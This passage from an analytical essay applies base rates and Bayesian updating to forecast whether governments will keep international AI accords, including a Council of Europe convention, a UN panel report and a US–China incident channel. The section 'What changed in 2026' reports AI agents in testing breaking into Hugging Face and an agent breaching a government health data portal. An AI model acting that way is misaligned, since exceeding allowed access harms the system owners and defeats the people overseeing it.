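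The strict rate for the AI commitments matches the G20 average of 71 per cent, but the scoring methods differ too much for the match to be meaningful.

### Why is compliance so high?

In the 1990s the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the best-known explanation of why states mostly keep their agreements. They argued that governments negotiate treaties for months or years and sign those that suit them. Once a rule exists, officials find it easier to follow than to reconsider it each time, and most accept that they ought to keep their word. On this view, deliberate cheating is rare. Breaches usually happen because the text is ambiguous, a government lacks the money or expertise to comply, or change takes longer than expected. They therefore recommended clarifying the rules, asking for reports and helping governments that are struggling, rather than punishing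 them.

Downs and colleagues replied that governments comply because they mostly promise little. Both sides can therefore accept the same high compliance rate. They disagree about what would happen if governments made promises that were hard to keep, which a record of easy promises cannot show.

The missed Seoul deadline for risk thresholds partly supports the Chayes explanation, since governments did not know how to estimate the risks. Chayes and Chayes also saw ambiguity as a cause of breaches, but in the AI accords it has mostly made breaches impossible to prove.

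The results on treaty design favour Downs and colleagues. Enforcement made a measurable difference, but reporting and oversight, which are close to what Chayes and Chayes recommended, did not. According to Nautilus, however, trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, which suggests that demanding promises don't always need the threat of punishment. This may be because a country that breaks a trade agreement can lose business even if no court penalises it, whereas an AI developer that breaks a promise to wait may gain business.

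Agreements may also attract the governments already most likely to comply. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons published evidence that governments behaved differently after accepting a set of monetary rules. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that this difference came more from which governments had joined than from the agreement itself. A later reanalysis that compared similar countries found that both played a part, according to Poliscidata's *New View on Treaty Effects*. By the same reasoning, companies that report under the G7 code of conduct for AI developers were probably already more careful than those that do not, even if reporting also makes them slightly more careful.

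### Using 75 per cent for a promise to hold back

Suppose the United States and China agree in 2027 that, for three years, neither will allow the release of any model above a certain level of hacking skill until outside experts have tested it. A forecaster uses the 75 per cent average for summit promises to conclude that the two countries will probably keep their word.

She has mistaken an average mark for a probability. At the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, the average mark was 80 per cent, but only 106 of the 160 individual marks, or 66 per cent, were for full compliance. All eight members complied fully with just four of the 20 commitments that analysts scored. Full compliance by every member hardly matters for a promise to support small firms, because seven governments can do so while the eighth does nothing, but it matters a great deal for a limit on AI models, which one country will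 probably abandon if it sees another breaking it. The United States and China both earned full marks on just one of the 13 Rio commitments, which was about supply chains for clean energy.

A government also has to observe a limit every day, whereas it can earn a good mark by announcing a programme at any time in the year. Even if the chance of a limit holding for one year were really 75 per cent, the chance of it holding for three would be 42 per cent (0.75³), assuming the risk stayed the same. The risk could rise, because each country would be most tempted to break the limit when the other seemed about to overtake it.

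Using only the weapons promises in the Toronto data would make the mistake worse. The G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Summit Compliance Data Sets by Issue, 1985-2013* (2015) gives an average of +0.65, or about 83 per cent, for 27 promises on non-proliferation, which is higher than the average for all subjects. But the first promise on the list calls on "all States" to work for a ban on landmines, so a government could comply by lobbying others. The G7 also scored +0.88 in 2024 for strengthening export controls on military technology, according to the G7 Research Group's *Non-Proliferation*, but export controls limit what other countries can buy. They can reduce the exporter's sales, but they do not stop it from building its own weapons. The G20 has made only two promises on non-proliferation, and Kirton lists no assessment of either.

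The forecaster can still use 75 per cent for parts of the agreement that resemble ordinary summit promises, such as a meeting between the two countries' testers or a published list of tests. For the limit itself, she would need a count of cases in which rivals agreed to give up something they wanted, including those in which they cheated. The Washington Naval Treaty and START would belong in that count, but two or three famous treaties are too few to establish a rate. Until she has a fuller count, she should present her estimate as her own judgement, not as a historical average. It should probably be well below 75 per cent.

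## How far should a small record move a historical rate?

For promises of reports, institutions and meetings, a forecaster can use the AI record to adjust a 75 per cent rate taken from older cases by as much as 20 percentage points. For limits on behaviour, the adjustment can only be very small. Only one such limit has been scored so far, and only on a lenient reading. The size of the adjustment should depend on how much the forecaster trusts the older cases and on how many independent AI cases there are.

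### The updating formula

On the commuter's new railway line, two of the first five trains were late, compared with a rate of 20 per cent on the old line. To combine the two records, she can decide how many trains on the new line the old record should count as. If she chooses ten, she adds ten imaginary trains, two of them late, to the five real ones. That makes four late trains out of 15, or 27 per cent.

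A forecaster can treat AI accords in the same way. She needs four numbers:

- p, the borrowed base rate
- m, the prior strength, which is the number of AI cases she treats that rate as being worth
- n, the number of AI commitments she can score
- k, the number of those that governments kept

The updated rate is then:

updated rate = (mp + k) ÷ (m + n)

Suppose p is 75 per cent, the round figure for G7 and G20 summit promises, and governments had kept one of six limits on their behaviour. With m = 20, the updated rate is (15 + 1) ÷ (20 + 6), or 62 per cent. With m = 4, it is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 6), or 40 per cent. The two forecasters have the same evidence and the same starting rate, so the 22-point gap comes entirely from m.

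The result is always a weighted average of the old rate and the new one. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* also describes this property of such estimates. The old rate's share of the weight is m ÷ (m + n). In the example, the old rate gets 77 per cent of the weight when m is 20 and 40 per cent when m is 4. Its share falls as AI cases accumulate. After 60 cases, even the forecaster who chose m = 20 would give it only a quarter of the weight.

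### What the formula assumes

The formula gives the mean of a beta-binomial model. The forecaster does not know the true rate at which governments keep a certain kind of promise, so she draws a curve over all the possible rates from 0 to 100 per cent, highest where she thinks the true rate probably lies. The beta distribution is a convenient family of such curves, and two numbers determine the shape of each one.

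Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that these two numbers can be read as "pseudo-counts", or imaginary successes and failures. With p at 75 per cent and m at 20, the forecaster starts with 15 imaginary kept promises and five imaginary broken ones. The "binomial" part of the name refers to the real cases, which the model treats as tosses of a coin that lands heads at the unknown rate. To update the curve, she adds the real successes to the 15 and the real failures to the five. One kept promise and five broken ones give 16 and 10, so the mean of the new curve is 16 ÷ 26. That is also the probability she should give that governments will keep the next promise of the same kind.

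The prior strength also determines how wide the curve is. Shiota, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give its variance as p(1 − p) ÷ (m + 1). The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the true rate might typically lie from p. It is about 9 percentage points when m is 20 and 19 points when m is 4. After the six cases in the example, the estimate of 62 per cent has a standard deviation of 9 points and the estimate of 40 per cent has one of 15 points. The second forecaster has therefore changed her estimate more and is still less sure of it.

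AI commitments fit the model imperfectly. It assumes that every case has the same underlying rate, that the cases are otherwise independent, and that each ends in success or failure, but many AI commitments receive half marks. The formula still gives a sensible weighted average when k includes halves, though the width of the curve is then only approximate.

### The actual counts

Five of the six limits in the AI accords are either impossible to judge or not yet due, so the scores shouldn't be read as one limit kept out of six. The sample size n is 1 on the lenient reading, which counts the remaining limit as kept, and 0 on the strict reading.

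The table applies the formula to the scores in "Why were reports and institutions delivered but few limits on behaviour?", with p set at 75 per cent throughout and half a mark for each partly kept commitment.

| Type | Lenient: kept | m = 20 | m = 4 | Strict: kept | m = 20 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5 of 6 | 77% | 80% | 2½ of 6 | 67% | 55% |
| Institutions | 7 of 7 | 81% | 91% | 6½ of 7 | 80% | 86% |
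| Procedures | 6 of 6 | 81% | 90% | 4½ of 6 | 75% | 75% |
| Behavioural constraints | 1 of 1 | 76% | 80% | 0 of 0 | 75% | 75% |
| All | 19 of 20 | 85% | 92% | 13½ of 19 | 73% | 72% |

For reports, the forecast depends more on which reader's scores are used than on the choice of m. With m = 4, a forecaster would give the next promised report an 80 per cent chance using the lenient reader's scores and 55 per cent using the strict reader's. The two readers disagree much less about institutions.

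The lenient result for behavioural constraints is hard to defend because a single unverifiable promise, the Biden–Xi sentence on nuclear weapons, raises the estimated chance that governments will respect a limit on AI from 75 per cent to 76 or 80. The strict count avoids this problem, but only by leaving the estimate at 75 per cent.

For limits on behaviour, the choice of p matters far more than the choice of m. If she starts at 50 per cent because rivals have more reason to break a limit than to skip a meeting, she stays at 50 per cent after applying the strict record, whether m is 4 or 400. Using the bottom row of the table doesn't solve this, since nearly all of its successes are meetings, reports and institutions.

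### Cases that share a cause

The formula treats twenty commitments as twenty independent pieces of evidence, but many AI commitments depend on the same governments, officials and events. The 20 that the lenient reader could score come from seven occasions: the G7 code, the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, the UN resolutions of July 2024 and August 2025, and the presidents' meetings in Lima and Washington. Some were almost certain to succeed or fail together. For example, if the UN had never set up its scientific panel, it would also have broken its promises of staff for the panel and of an annual report.

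Medical researchers have a similar problem when they survey patients from the same clinic, who tend to be alike. In the extreme case where all the patients at a clinic are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them, according to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that a set of related cases is worth. If r is the correlation between any two cases, then:

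effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When the correlation r between cases is 0, they are independent and all of them count. The effective number of cases falls as r rises, reaching one when r is 1 because the cases then always turn out alike. Six cases with a correlation of 0.5 count as 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7.

To use this in the updating formula, the forecaster keeps the observed rate but reduces the number of cases. One kept promise out of six becomes about 0.29 out of 1.71. With m = 4, the updated rate is (3 + 0.29) ÷ (4 + 1.71), or 57.5 per cent. It would be 40 per cent if the six promises were independent. The table shows the same example for other correlations.

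| Correlation (r) | Six cases are worth | Updated rate, m = 20 | Updated rate, m = 4 | Twenty cases are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 61.5% | 40.0% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 65.3% | 45.8% | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 67.4% | 50.0% | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 72.2% | 63.3% | 1 |

More cases of the same kind add less information when their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand cases would count for slightly less than two independent ones. With m = 4, the lenient reader's 19 successes out of 20 would then raise a 75 per cent rate to 81 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if the cases were independent.

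Nobody has measured the correlation between AI commitments, but 0.5 would be high by the standards of other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations within groups lie between 0 and 0.20, although the range is very wide. The AI scores also offer some support for a lower figure, since the most obvious shared cause, the change of American president, directly explains only one of the strict reader's "partly kept" scores. A correlation near 0.5 or above is plausible within a single UN resolution, and about 0.2 seems more reasonable across the whole record, though both figures are guesses.

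Two promises that share an unknown rate are already related, because learning that governments kept one raises the estimate for the other. The beta-binomial model accounts for this link. To avoid counting it twice, the correlation r should cover only additional links, such as an election that affects several promises at once.

### What would none out of six prove?

Even if all six limits had come due and governments had broken every one, the true rate at which governments keep such promises could still be well above zero.

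The usual way to find out how far above zero it could be is to look for the rate at which a run of six failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a certain side effect. At 95 per cent confidence, it is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 6, the upper limit is 39 per cent. If governments kept 39 per cent of such promises, each one would have a 61 per cent chance of failing, and the chance of all six failing would be about 5 per cent (0.61⁶). The well-known shortcut, 3 ÷ n, would give 50 per cent here, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples of more than 30.

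Six independent failures would therefore be enough to reject a rate of 75 per cent, and so would three. But even six would not show that such promises are worthless, since a promise with a 39 per cent chance of success may well be worth having. It would take 29 independent failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 10 per cent. If the six cases counted as only 1.7 independent cases, the limit would rise to about 83 per cent, and a rate of 75 per cent could no longer be rejected.

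A small perfect record is equally easy to overrate. If all n promises were kept, the lowest true rate consistent with that record at the 5 per cent level is 0.05^(1/n). For the seven institutions that the lenient reader counts as kept, this is 65 per cent, even if the seven were independent. They are therefore weak evidence that governments keep promises to create AI institutions more often than ordinary summit promises. For the single behavioural constraint that counts as kept, the lowest rate is 5 per cent.

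The strict reader's score for behavioural constraints is zero out of zero, not zero out of six. Because no cases were scored, the record is consistent with any rate of follow-through.

### Promises not yet due

Seven of the 39 commitments are not yet due, so they belong in neither k nor n. Including them can change the result a great deal. On the lenient reading with m = 4, the updated rate for constraints is 80 per cent if the two not yet due are left out, 57 per cent if they are counted as failures, and 86 per cent if they are counted as successes.

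Leaving them out could also skew the record, because promises that come due early may be the easier ones. Five of the seven are duties under the Council of Europe convention, which needs several national parliaments to act, while the scored commitments include three summits or meetings that needed little more than a host. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A three-month trial can easily miss a harm that takes three years to appear, and a short record with no broken promises can miss later failures in the same way.

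One remedy is to score every commitment at the same age, for instance by asking whether governments delivered what they promised within three years of agreeing to it. A treaty duty that still bound nobody by then would count as undelivered instead of being left out of the record indefinitely. The drawback is that only the G7 code and the Bletchley texts had reached that age by December 2026.

Waiting will not help with commitments that are impossible to judge, so a forecaster can only test how much they might matter. If governments had broken all four constraints that the strict reader cannot judge, the updated rate would be 63 per cent with m = 20 and 38 per cent with m = 4.

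### The accords nobody hears about

Every scored accord attracted a good deal of attention when governments agreed to it. Other AI commitments from the same years have no scores, including a US-led declaration on military AI and bilateral agreements between safety institutes. If governments follow through on well-known accords more or less often than on obscure ones, the rate for the scored accords will be wrong for AI accords in general.

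Scoring only famous accords can bias the estimated rate of follow-through. Governments might keep more of the promises in those accords because journalists ask about them and the next summit creates a deadline. For example, if there were 40 AI accords with the same number of promises in each, and governments kept 90 per cent of the promises in the ten famous ones but only 50 per cent in the other 30, the true rate would be 60 per cent. Scoring only the famous ten would give an estimate 30 points too high. The bias could also run the other way, because two agencies may quietly carry out all of a narrow technical agreement, while leaders at a summit may promise more than their ministries can manage.

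Incomplete coverage also weakens conclusions about what is missing. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no one who answers a survey reports a burglary. This is much better evidence that burglary is rare if 99 per cent of residents answered than if 10 per cent did. Similarly, finding no rule against releasing a particular kind of model would be stronger evidence that none exists if the search had covered every AI accord, including regional and bilateral ones.

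Medicines regulators worry about a similar bias when a company chooses which old trials to rely on. In a non-binding draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to set their criteria for including studies before searching for them, so that they cannot favour the most flattering results. A forecaster could likewise write down what counts as an AI accord, list every text that qualifies and only then look up what happened. If the list were too long, she could score a random sample.

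### Choosing m by judging similarity

The simplest way to choose m is to judge how closely the old cases resemble the new ones. The FDA draft lists things to compare when combining an old trial with a new one, including the patients, the outcome, how researchers measured it, how recent the data are and whether treatment has changed since. Most of these have an equivalent for AI accords.

| Point of comparison | Summit promises and AI accords | Effect on m |
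|---|---|---|
| Parties | Many of the same governments | Higher |
| Subject of the promise | Similar for talks and programmes, different for limits on models | Higher for the first, lower for the second |
| Measurement | Average marks for each member, against one joint score | Lower |
| Recency | G7 promises go back to 1975 | Lower for the older ones |
| Changed conditions | Companies control much of the conduct, and AI can change a lot before a deadline | Lower |

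The table gives directions but no number, so two sensible people could still choose prior strengths of 4 and 20. This difficulty is common. *Bayesian approach for sample size determination, illustrated with Soil Health Card data*, a study of zinc deficiency in Indian soils, sets the prior strength by dividing the number of old soil records in each district by 1,000. The paper describes this as an arbitrary choice, made to keep the curves from becoming too narrow. The resulting strengths were 48 in one district and 20 in another.

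A forecaster can at least make her choice of m easier to criticise by stating what it means. If she chooses m = 20, she would need 20 independent AI cases to trust the AI record as much as the historical rate. If that seems too many or too few for a promise to hold a meeting, she should change m. She should also choose separate values for meetings and for limits.

### Discounting old data

Power priors start from the old data rather than a judgement about m. The forecaster chooses a discount between 0 and 1 and counts each old case as that fraction of a new one. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) credits Ibrahim and Chen with proposing the method in 2000. The name comes from raising the likelihood of the old data (how probable the data would be at each possible rate) to the power of the discount. For cases that end in success or failure, this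 amounts to multiplying the numbers of old successes and failures by the discount, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows. The prior strength is the discount times the number of old cases.

*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons to discount old data. The old cases may differ from the new ones, and a very large set of old data can overwhelm a small set of new data. The FDA draft describes the second problem in trials on children. If a company gave its adult results full weight, they would often determine the conclusion regardless of the results in children.

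The G20's record on summit promises would also overwhelm the record on AI accords. At full weight, its 447 assessments would make m 447, and one kept AI promise out of six would lower the estimate only from the G20 average of 71 per cent to 70 per cent. Halving that weight would still give 70 per cent after rounding. To get m = 20, the forecaster has to treat about 22 G20 assessments as worth one AI case, and to get m = 4, about 112. She can use these ratios to check her choice of m. A ratio of 22 to 1 may discount the G20 record too heavily when both promises are to hold talks, but 112 to 1 could still give it too much weight when the AI promise is a limit and the G20 promises are mostly about programmes and spending.

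The main criticism of power priors is that the discount is hard to choose, as *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* acknowledges. Statisticians have tried to estimate it from the data, discounting less when the old and new results agree. But *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) found that one standard version discounted the old results even when the two agreed almost perfectly. In its example, the old and new estimates were 0.16 and 0.15, with equal uncertainty, and the method still did not give the old estimate full weight. A handful of related AI cases would in any event provide very little evidence about the right discount.

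A mixture prior is a simpler way to let the data determine how much the historical rate should count. The forecaster divides her confidence between a curve based on that rate and one that leaves it out. If she gives half the weight to the curve with p at 75 per cent and m at 20, and half to a flat curve on which every rate is equally likely, her starting estimate is 62.5 per cent. If governments then kept one promise out of six, that result would be so unlikely under the first curve that its weight would fall from 50 to 7 per cent. Her estimate would drop to 28 per cent, compared with 62 per cent if she had used the first curve alone.

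This protects her if summit promises turn out to be irrelevant to AI. But if the five failures all had the same cause, such as one government's change of policy, she would have discarded the historical rate based on little more than one event.

### Estimating the variation between fields

Hierarchical models set m according to how much follow-through rates differ between policy fields. In these models, each field, such as trade, health or AI, has its own rate, drawn from one common distribution. If the known fields have similar rates, AI's rate is probably similar too, so m should be high, but it should be low if the rates vary widely. The FDA draft cites a diabetes trial in which researchers used such a model to compare a drug's effects in different regions of the world. Each region's estimate was a weighted average of its own result and the overall one.

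The variance formula from Shiota and colleagues links the two quantities. If s is the standard deviation of the rates between fields, then:

m = p(1 − p) ÷ s² − 1

With p at 75 per cent, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives an m of about 18, and one of 20 points gives an m of about 4. The two forecasters in the original example therefore disagree about how much follow-through differs from one field to another, which they could in principle measure.

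The G20 scores allow a rough estimate. The averages by subject range from 60 to 81 per cent, excluding regional security, which was assessed only once. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so s is at most 10.5 points. With p at the G20's 71 per cent, this gives an m of 18 or more. Some of the spread between subjects must also be due to chance, because several averages are based on few assessments, and removing that part would raise m further.

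This supports a value near 20 or above for AI promises that resemble ordinary G20 ones, but not for limits on AI. Hierarchical models treat the fields as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect one to score higher than another. The FDA draft gives an example where this assumption fails, in which a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule should work better in patients whose tumours have it. A forecaster has similar grounds to expect governments to keep a limit on AI less often than a promise of cooperation. To choose a value for limits, she would need the missing rates from fields in which rivals had agreed to hold back.

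Whichever method the forecaster prefers, she should ideally choose m before she sees the results. The FDA draft notes that it can help to decide how much to borrow without knowing the outcomes of the old trials. It is too late to do this for the AI commitments already scored. But the second UN Dialogue, the consultations on common understandings and perhaps the first duties under the Council of Europe convention will come due from 2027, and she can write down p and m for each of them now.

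## Should the AI record replace the historical rates?

The AI record should not replace the historical rates for forecasting whether governments will keep a promise, because the record is short and contains almost no demanding promises. But a forecaster can use the AI record alone to estimate what the next accord will contain, since the historical rates don't cover that.

### The case for replacing

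The AI record covers the governments that matter most in forecasting the next AI accord, which are the United States, China, the EU and Britain. All four have already made several AI promises and have to deal with the same few companies. The G20 average of 71 per cent also includes promises on subjects far from AI, such as crime and corruption.

The AI scores also measure what forecasters usually want to know, recording for each promise whether a report came out or an institution existed by a certain date. The Toronto figure is only an average score. Supporters of replacement can reasonably argue that 20 relevant cases are more useful than 447 that measure something else.

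The AI record also shows what governments choose to promise. About a third of the commitments were impossible to judge, and few set limits on behaviour. The Toronto averages cannot show this, because the analysts choose which commitments to score.

### The case for updating

Replacing the historical rate completely means setting the prior strength, m, to zero in the updating formula. On the lenient reading, the formula would then give a 100 per cent chance that governments will create the next AI institution they promise, because they created all seven that could be scored. That estimate is far too confident. For limits on behaviour, the strict reading gives 0 ÷ 0, so the AI record alone provides no estimate.

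Because the 20 scored cases share causes, they may also be worth only about four independent ones.

The AI record also cannot show much about how long commitments last, because the oldest accord only turned three in October 2026. Older treaties lose members as they age, and the United States stopped backing the international scientific report little more than two years after Bletchley. The G20 scores for promises made at Rio at least show how one government's compliance can fall after an election.

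The lack of promises that require a large sacrifice is harder to fix. Governments have spent money and officials' time on AI accords, but none is known to have given up a model or a weapon because of one. The summit averages have much the same weakness, so combining the two records improves estimates of whether governments will keep promises to issue reports or hold meetings, but not promises to accept limits.

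### What changed in 2026

Both sides assume that past cases still apply, but events in 2026 put that in doubt. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported.

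The UN's scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face incident. The brief's central point, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, is that developers can often fix an AI system that gives wrong answers by making it more competent, but greater competence can make matters worse if the system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its user intends.

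Calls for restraint grew after the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to stay in control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

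Governments also began to discuss a larger deal. dpa-AFX reported that the September call for human oversight of AI included the idea of an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. According to Uuk, the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI.

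The American position is less clear. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what Trump's "joint guardrails" with Xi would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

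The incidents could strengthen or weaken follow-through. A government that has seen agents escape from a test has more reason to accept a limit and keep to it. But more capable AI also gives governments more to lose by falling behind a rival. The agreements made since July resemble earlier ones. They include a dialogue, a communication channel, a declaration and an understanding without a text. So the AI record still seems to describe the kinds of promise that governments make, although five months is a short period to judge from.

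Replacing the historical rates would not solve this problem, because most of the AI record also dates from before the incidents. A forecaster who thinks conditions have changed should give both records less weight. For institutions on the strict reading, with m at 20, halving both weights leaves the estimate at 80 per cent but increases its standard deviation from about 8 percentage points to 11. The change in conditions therefore justifies widening the range, but not raising or lowering the estimate.

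An accord between the Trump administration and companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI will provide an early test, though it is not an agreement between governments. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If several companies miss even these dates, the incidents will have had less effect than the speeches suggest.

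### Three open promises

The table applies both records to three promises that could be settled by the end of 2027. The combined estimates are judgements informed by the calculations, not direct results of the formula.

| Outcome by 31 December 2027 | Borrowed rate | AI record | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention in force | 60% by age alone, 1–8% by pace | About 1% | 5% |
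| UN panel publishes a full report | 75% | 42–83% for promised reports | 90% |
| Public evidence that the US–China incident channel is in use | 75% for an ordinary summit promise | 93–100% for creating institutions, none on use | 30% |

### The Council of Europe convention

The convention needs its fifth ratification by 31 August 2027 to enter into force before 1 January 2028. At the latest count, on 23 October 2026, it still needed four more.

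There has been one ratification in about 26 months. If that rate stays fixed, the expected number in the nine months from the start of December 2026 is 9 ÷ 26, or about 0.35. If ratifications also arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting events over time, and the chance of four or more is about 0.05 per cent.

But a single ratification is a poor guide to the rate. The forecaster can allow for this with a gamma curve, which covers the possible rates of an event over time much as a beta curve covers possible proportions. A common version adds half an imaginary ratification to the real one. Averaging over all the rates on this curve gives about 1 per cent, some twenty times the fixed-rate result. The average is higher because the curve includes faster rates, and even doubling the fixed rate makes four ratifications about twelve times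 as likely.

Similar conventions look much more encouraging at first. Of the five earlier ones that took effect, three had done so by the age the AI convention will reach on 1 December 2027, one with only five days to spare. That gives a historical rate of 60 per cent, or 50 per cent if the data protection protocol, which has not yet taken effect, counts as a sixth case.

This rate does not account for the AI convention having only one ratification. The pace of ratification is a better comparison. The three older conventions in the group that needed five ratifications took roughly 28 to 56 months to collect them, assuming a waiting period like the AI convention's. At their average speeds, the chance of four more ratifications in nine months is between 1 and 8 per cent.

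The estimates range from 0.05 to 60 per cent because the calculations make different assumptions. The lowest assumes that the slow start is permanent and precisely measured, while the highest assumes that the convention is typical and leaves out its slow start. Governments often need a couple of years to prepare a ratification, and several may then finish at about the same time. The seven EU candidates that have signed could follow the EU in this way. However, Croatia, Estonia and Hungary, three of the four countries that ratified the cybercrime convention early, are now in the EU, whose members seem to be leaving ratification of the AI convention to the EU itself.

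An estimate of 5 per cent allows for a cluster of ratifications without assuming one. It should be revised quickly if the number of ratifications changes. One ratification by a member state between the October count and the start of December would have raised the result of the gamma calculation from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, and two would have raised it to about 33 per cent. If no member state has ratified by the end of March 2027, the chance will be close to zero.

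### The UN panel's full report

The UN expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. For this forecast, a document counts if the panel publishes it by 31 December and presents it as a full report. Another preliminary report or a short brief would not count.

If the estimate starts at 75 per cent and m is 20, the AI record for reports raises it to 77 per cent on the lenient reading and lowers it to 67 per cent on the strict one. Both figures are probably too low, because the calculation does not separate reports that had a dedicated group of writers from those that did not. The two that the strict reader scored as failures, the Seoul threshold proposals and the UN report on developing countries' challenges, had no such group. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel each had one, and both published something by their first deadline.

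In both cases, though, that first publication was unfinished. The full safety report came eight months after its deadline. If the UN panel's full report were due at the New York Dialogue in May 2027 and were also eight months late, it would not appear until January 2028. The risk of such a delay is the main reason to stop at 90 per cent. For publication before the Dialogue, 75 per cent seems more reasonable.

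A loss of donors would lower the estimate, since the panel has no budget of its own. Tony Oweke warns in a Council on Foreign Relations article that scientific bodies can wither if they lose the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. But losing that balance would probably damage the report's influence before it stopped publication. A draft sent to outside reviewers early in 2027 would be a good sign.

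### The US–China incident channel

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese governments promising the channel in almost the same words. The Chinese commitment is therefore firmer than it appears from the passage War on the Rocks quoted.

The channel counts as "in use" if either government, or an official quoted in the press, confirms that at least one message has passed through it, even as a test. An announcement that it has opened is not enough. Three things have to happen:

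1. The governments set up the channel (75 per cent).
2. They send a message through it (70 per cent if it exists).
3. The public learns of the message (60 per cent if they send one).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 31.5 per cent, or about 30. Only the first is based on much of a record. With m at 20, the formula gives about 80 per cent for a promised AI institution, and the lack of a deadline is a reason to lower that estimate slightly. The US–China Board of Trade is an encouraging comparison because it came out of the May summit and held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

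An AI channel is harder to set up because the governments have to decide what to report. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) wanted the November talks to settle which incidents count, how quickly to report them and what happens if a country fails to.

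Both governments also depend on what companies tell them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents. According to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the United States has no federal law that specifically requires such reporting, while China has broad powers over its companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies. Either government could still send a warning without such a system, but it might learn of an incident too late.

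The second and third probabilities are guesses. Officials can easily send a test message and may want to publicise it. They have more reason to keep a real incident secret, especially if it exposes a weakness in their own networks. The Cold War hotline suggests that use in a crisis could take years, since the first American use mentioned by War on the Rocks came in 1967, four years after the agreement. At the end of 2027, the AI channel would be only fifteen months old, counting from the September agreement.

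The most useful new evidence would be a published definition of an incident and a named contact office in each country. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had confirmed another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If neither meeting leads to a definition or a contact point by the middle of 2027, 15 per cent would be a better estimate. A serious incident that spread between the two countries' networks would raise the estimate, provided the channel already existed.

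### Which record for which outcome?

The AI record is enough on its own to forecast what the next accord will contain. The accord will probably provide for meetings, reports and institutions, and include several promises too vague to judge. A specific limit on what companies may build or release would depart from everything governments agreed to between 2023 and 2026.

She should update the historical rate, with m at around 20, to estimate whether governments will deliver a report, meeting or institution. She can then adjust for details that the averages hide, such as whether someone in particular has to write the report. Whether something gets used is a separate question from whether it exists, as the incident channel shows.

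Treaties need a separate comparison because the Council of Europe convention is the only AI treaty in the record. How quickly similar conventions were ratified, combined with the current number of ratifications, is a more useful guide than the AI scores or the summit averages. Only the older records are long enough to help predict whether governments will stay in an agreement for ten or twenty years.

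Neither record provides a usable rate for limits that require governments to give up something they value. A forecaster has to judge how much each government would gain by breaking the limit, whether others could detect the breach, and how they would respond. She should not raise her estimate of compliance just because the same governments held their meetings on time.
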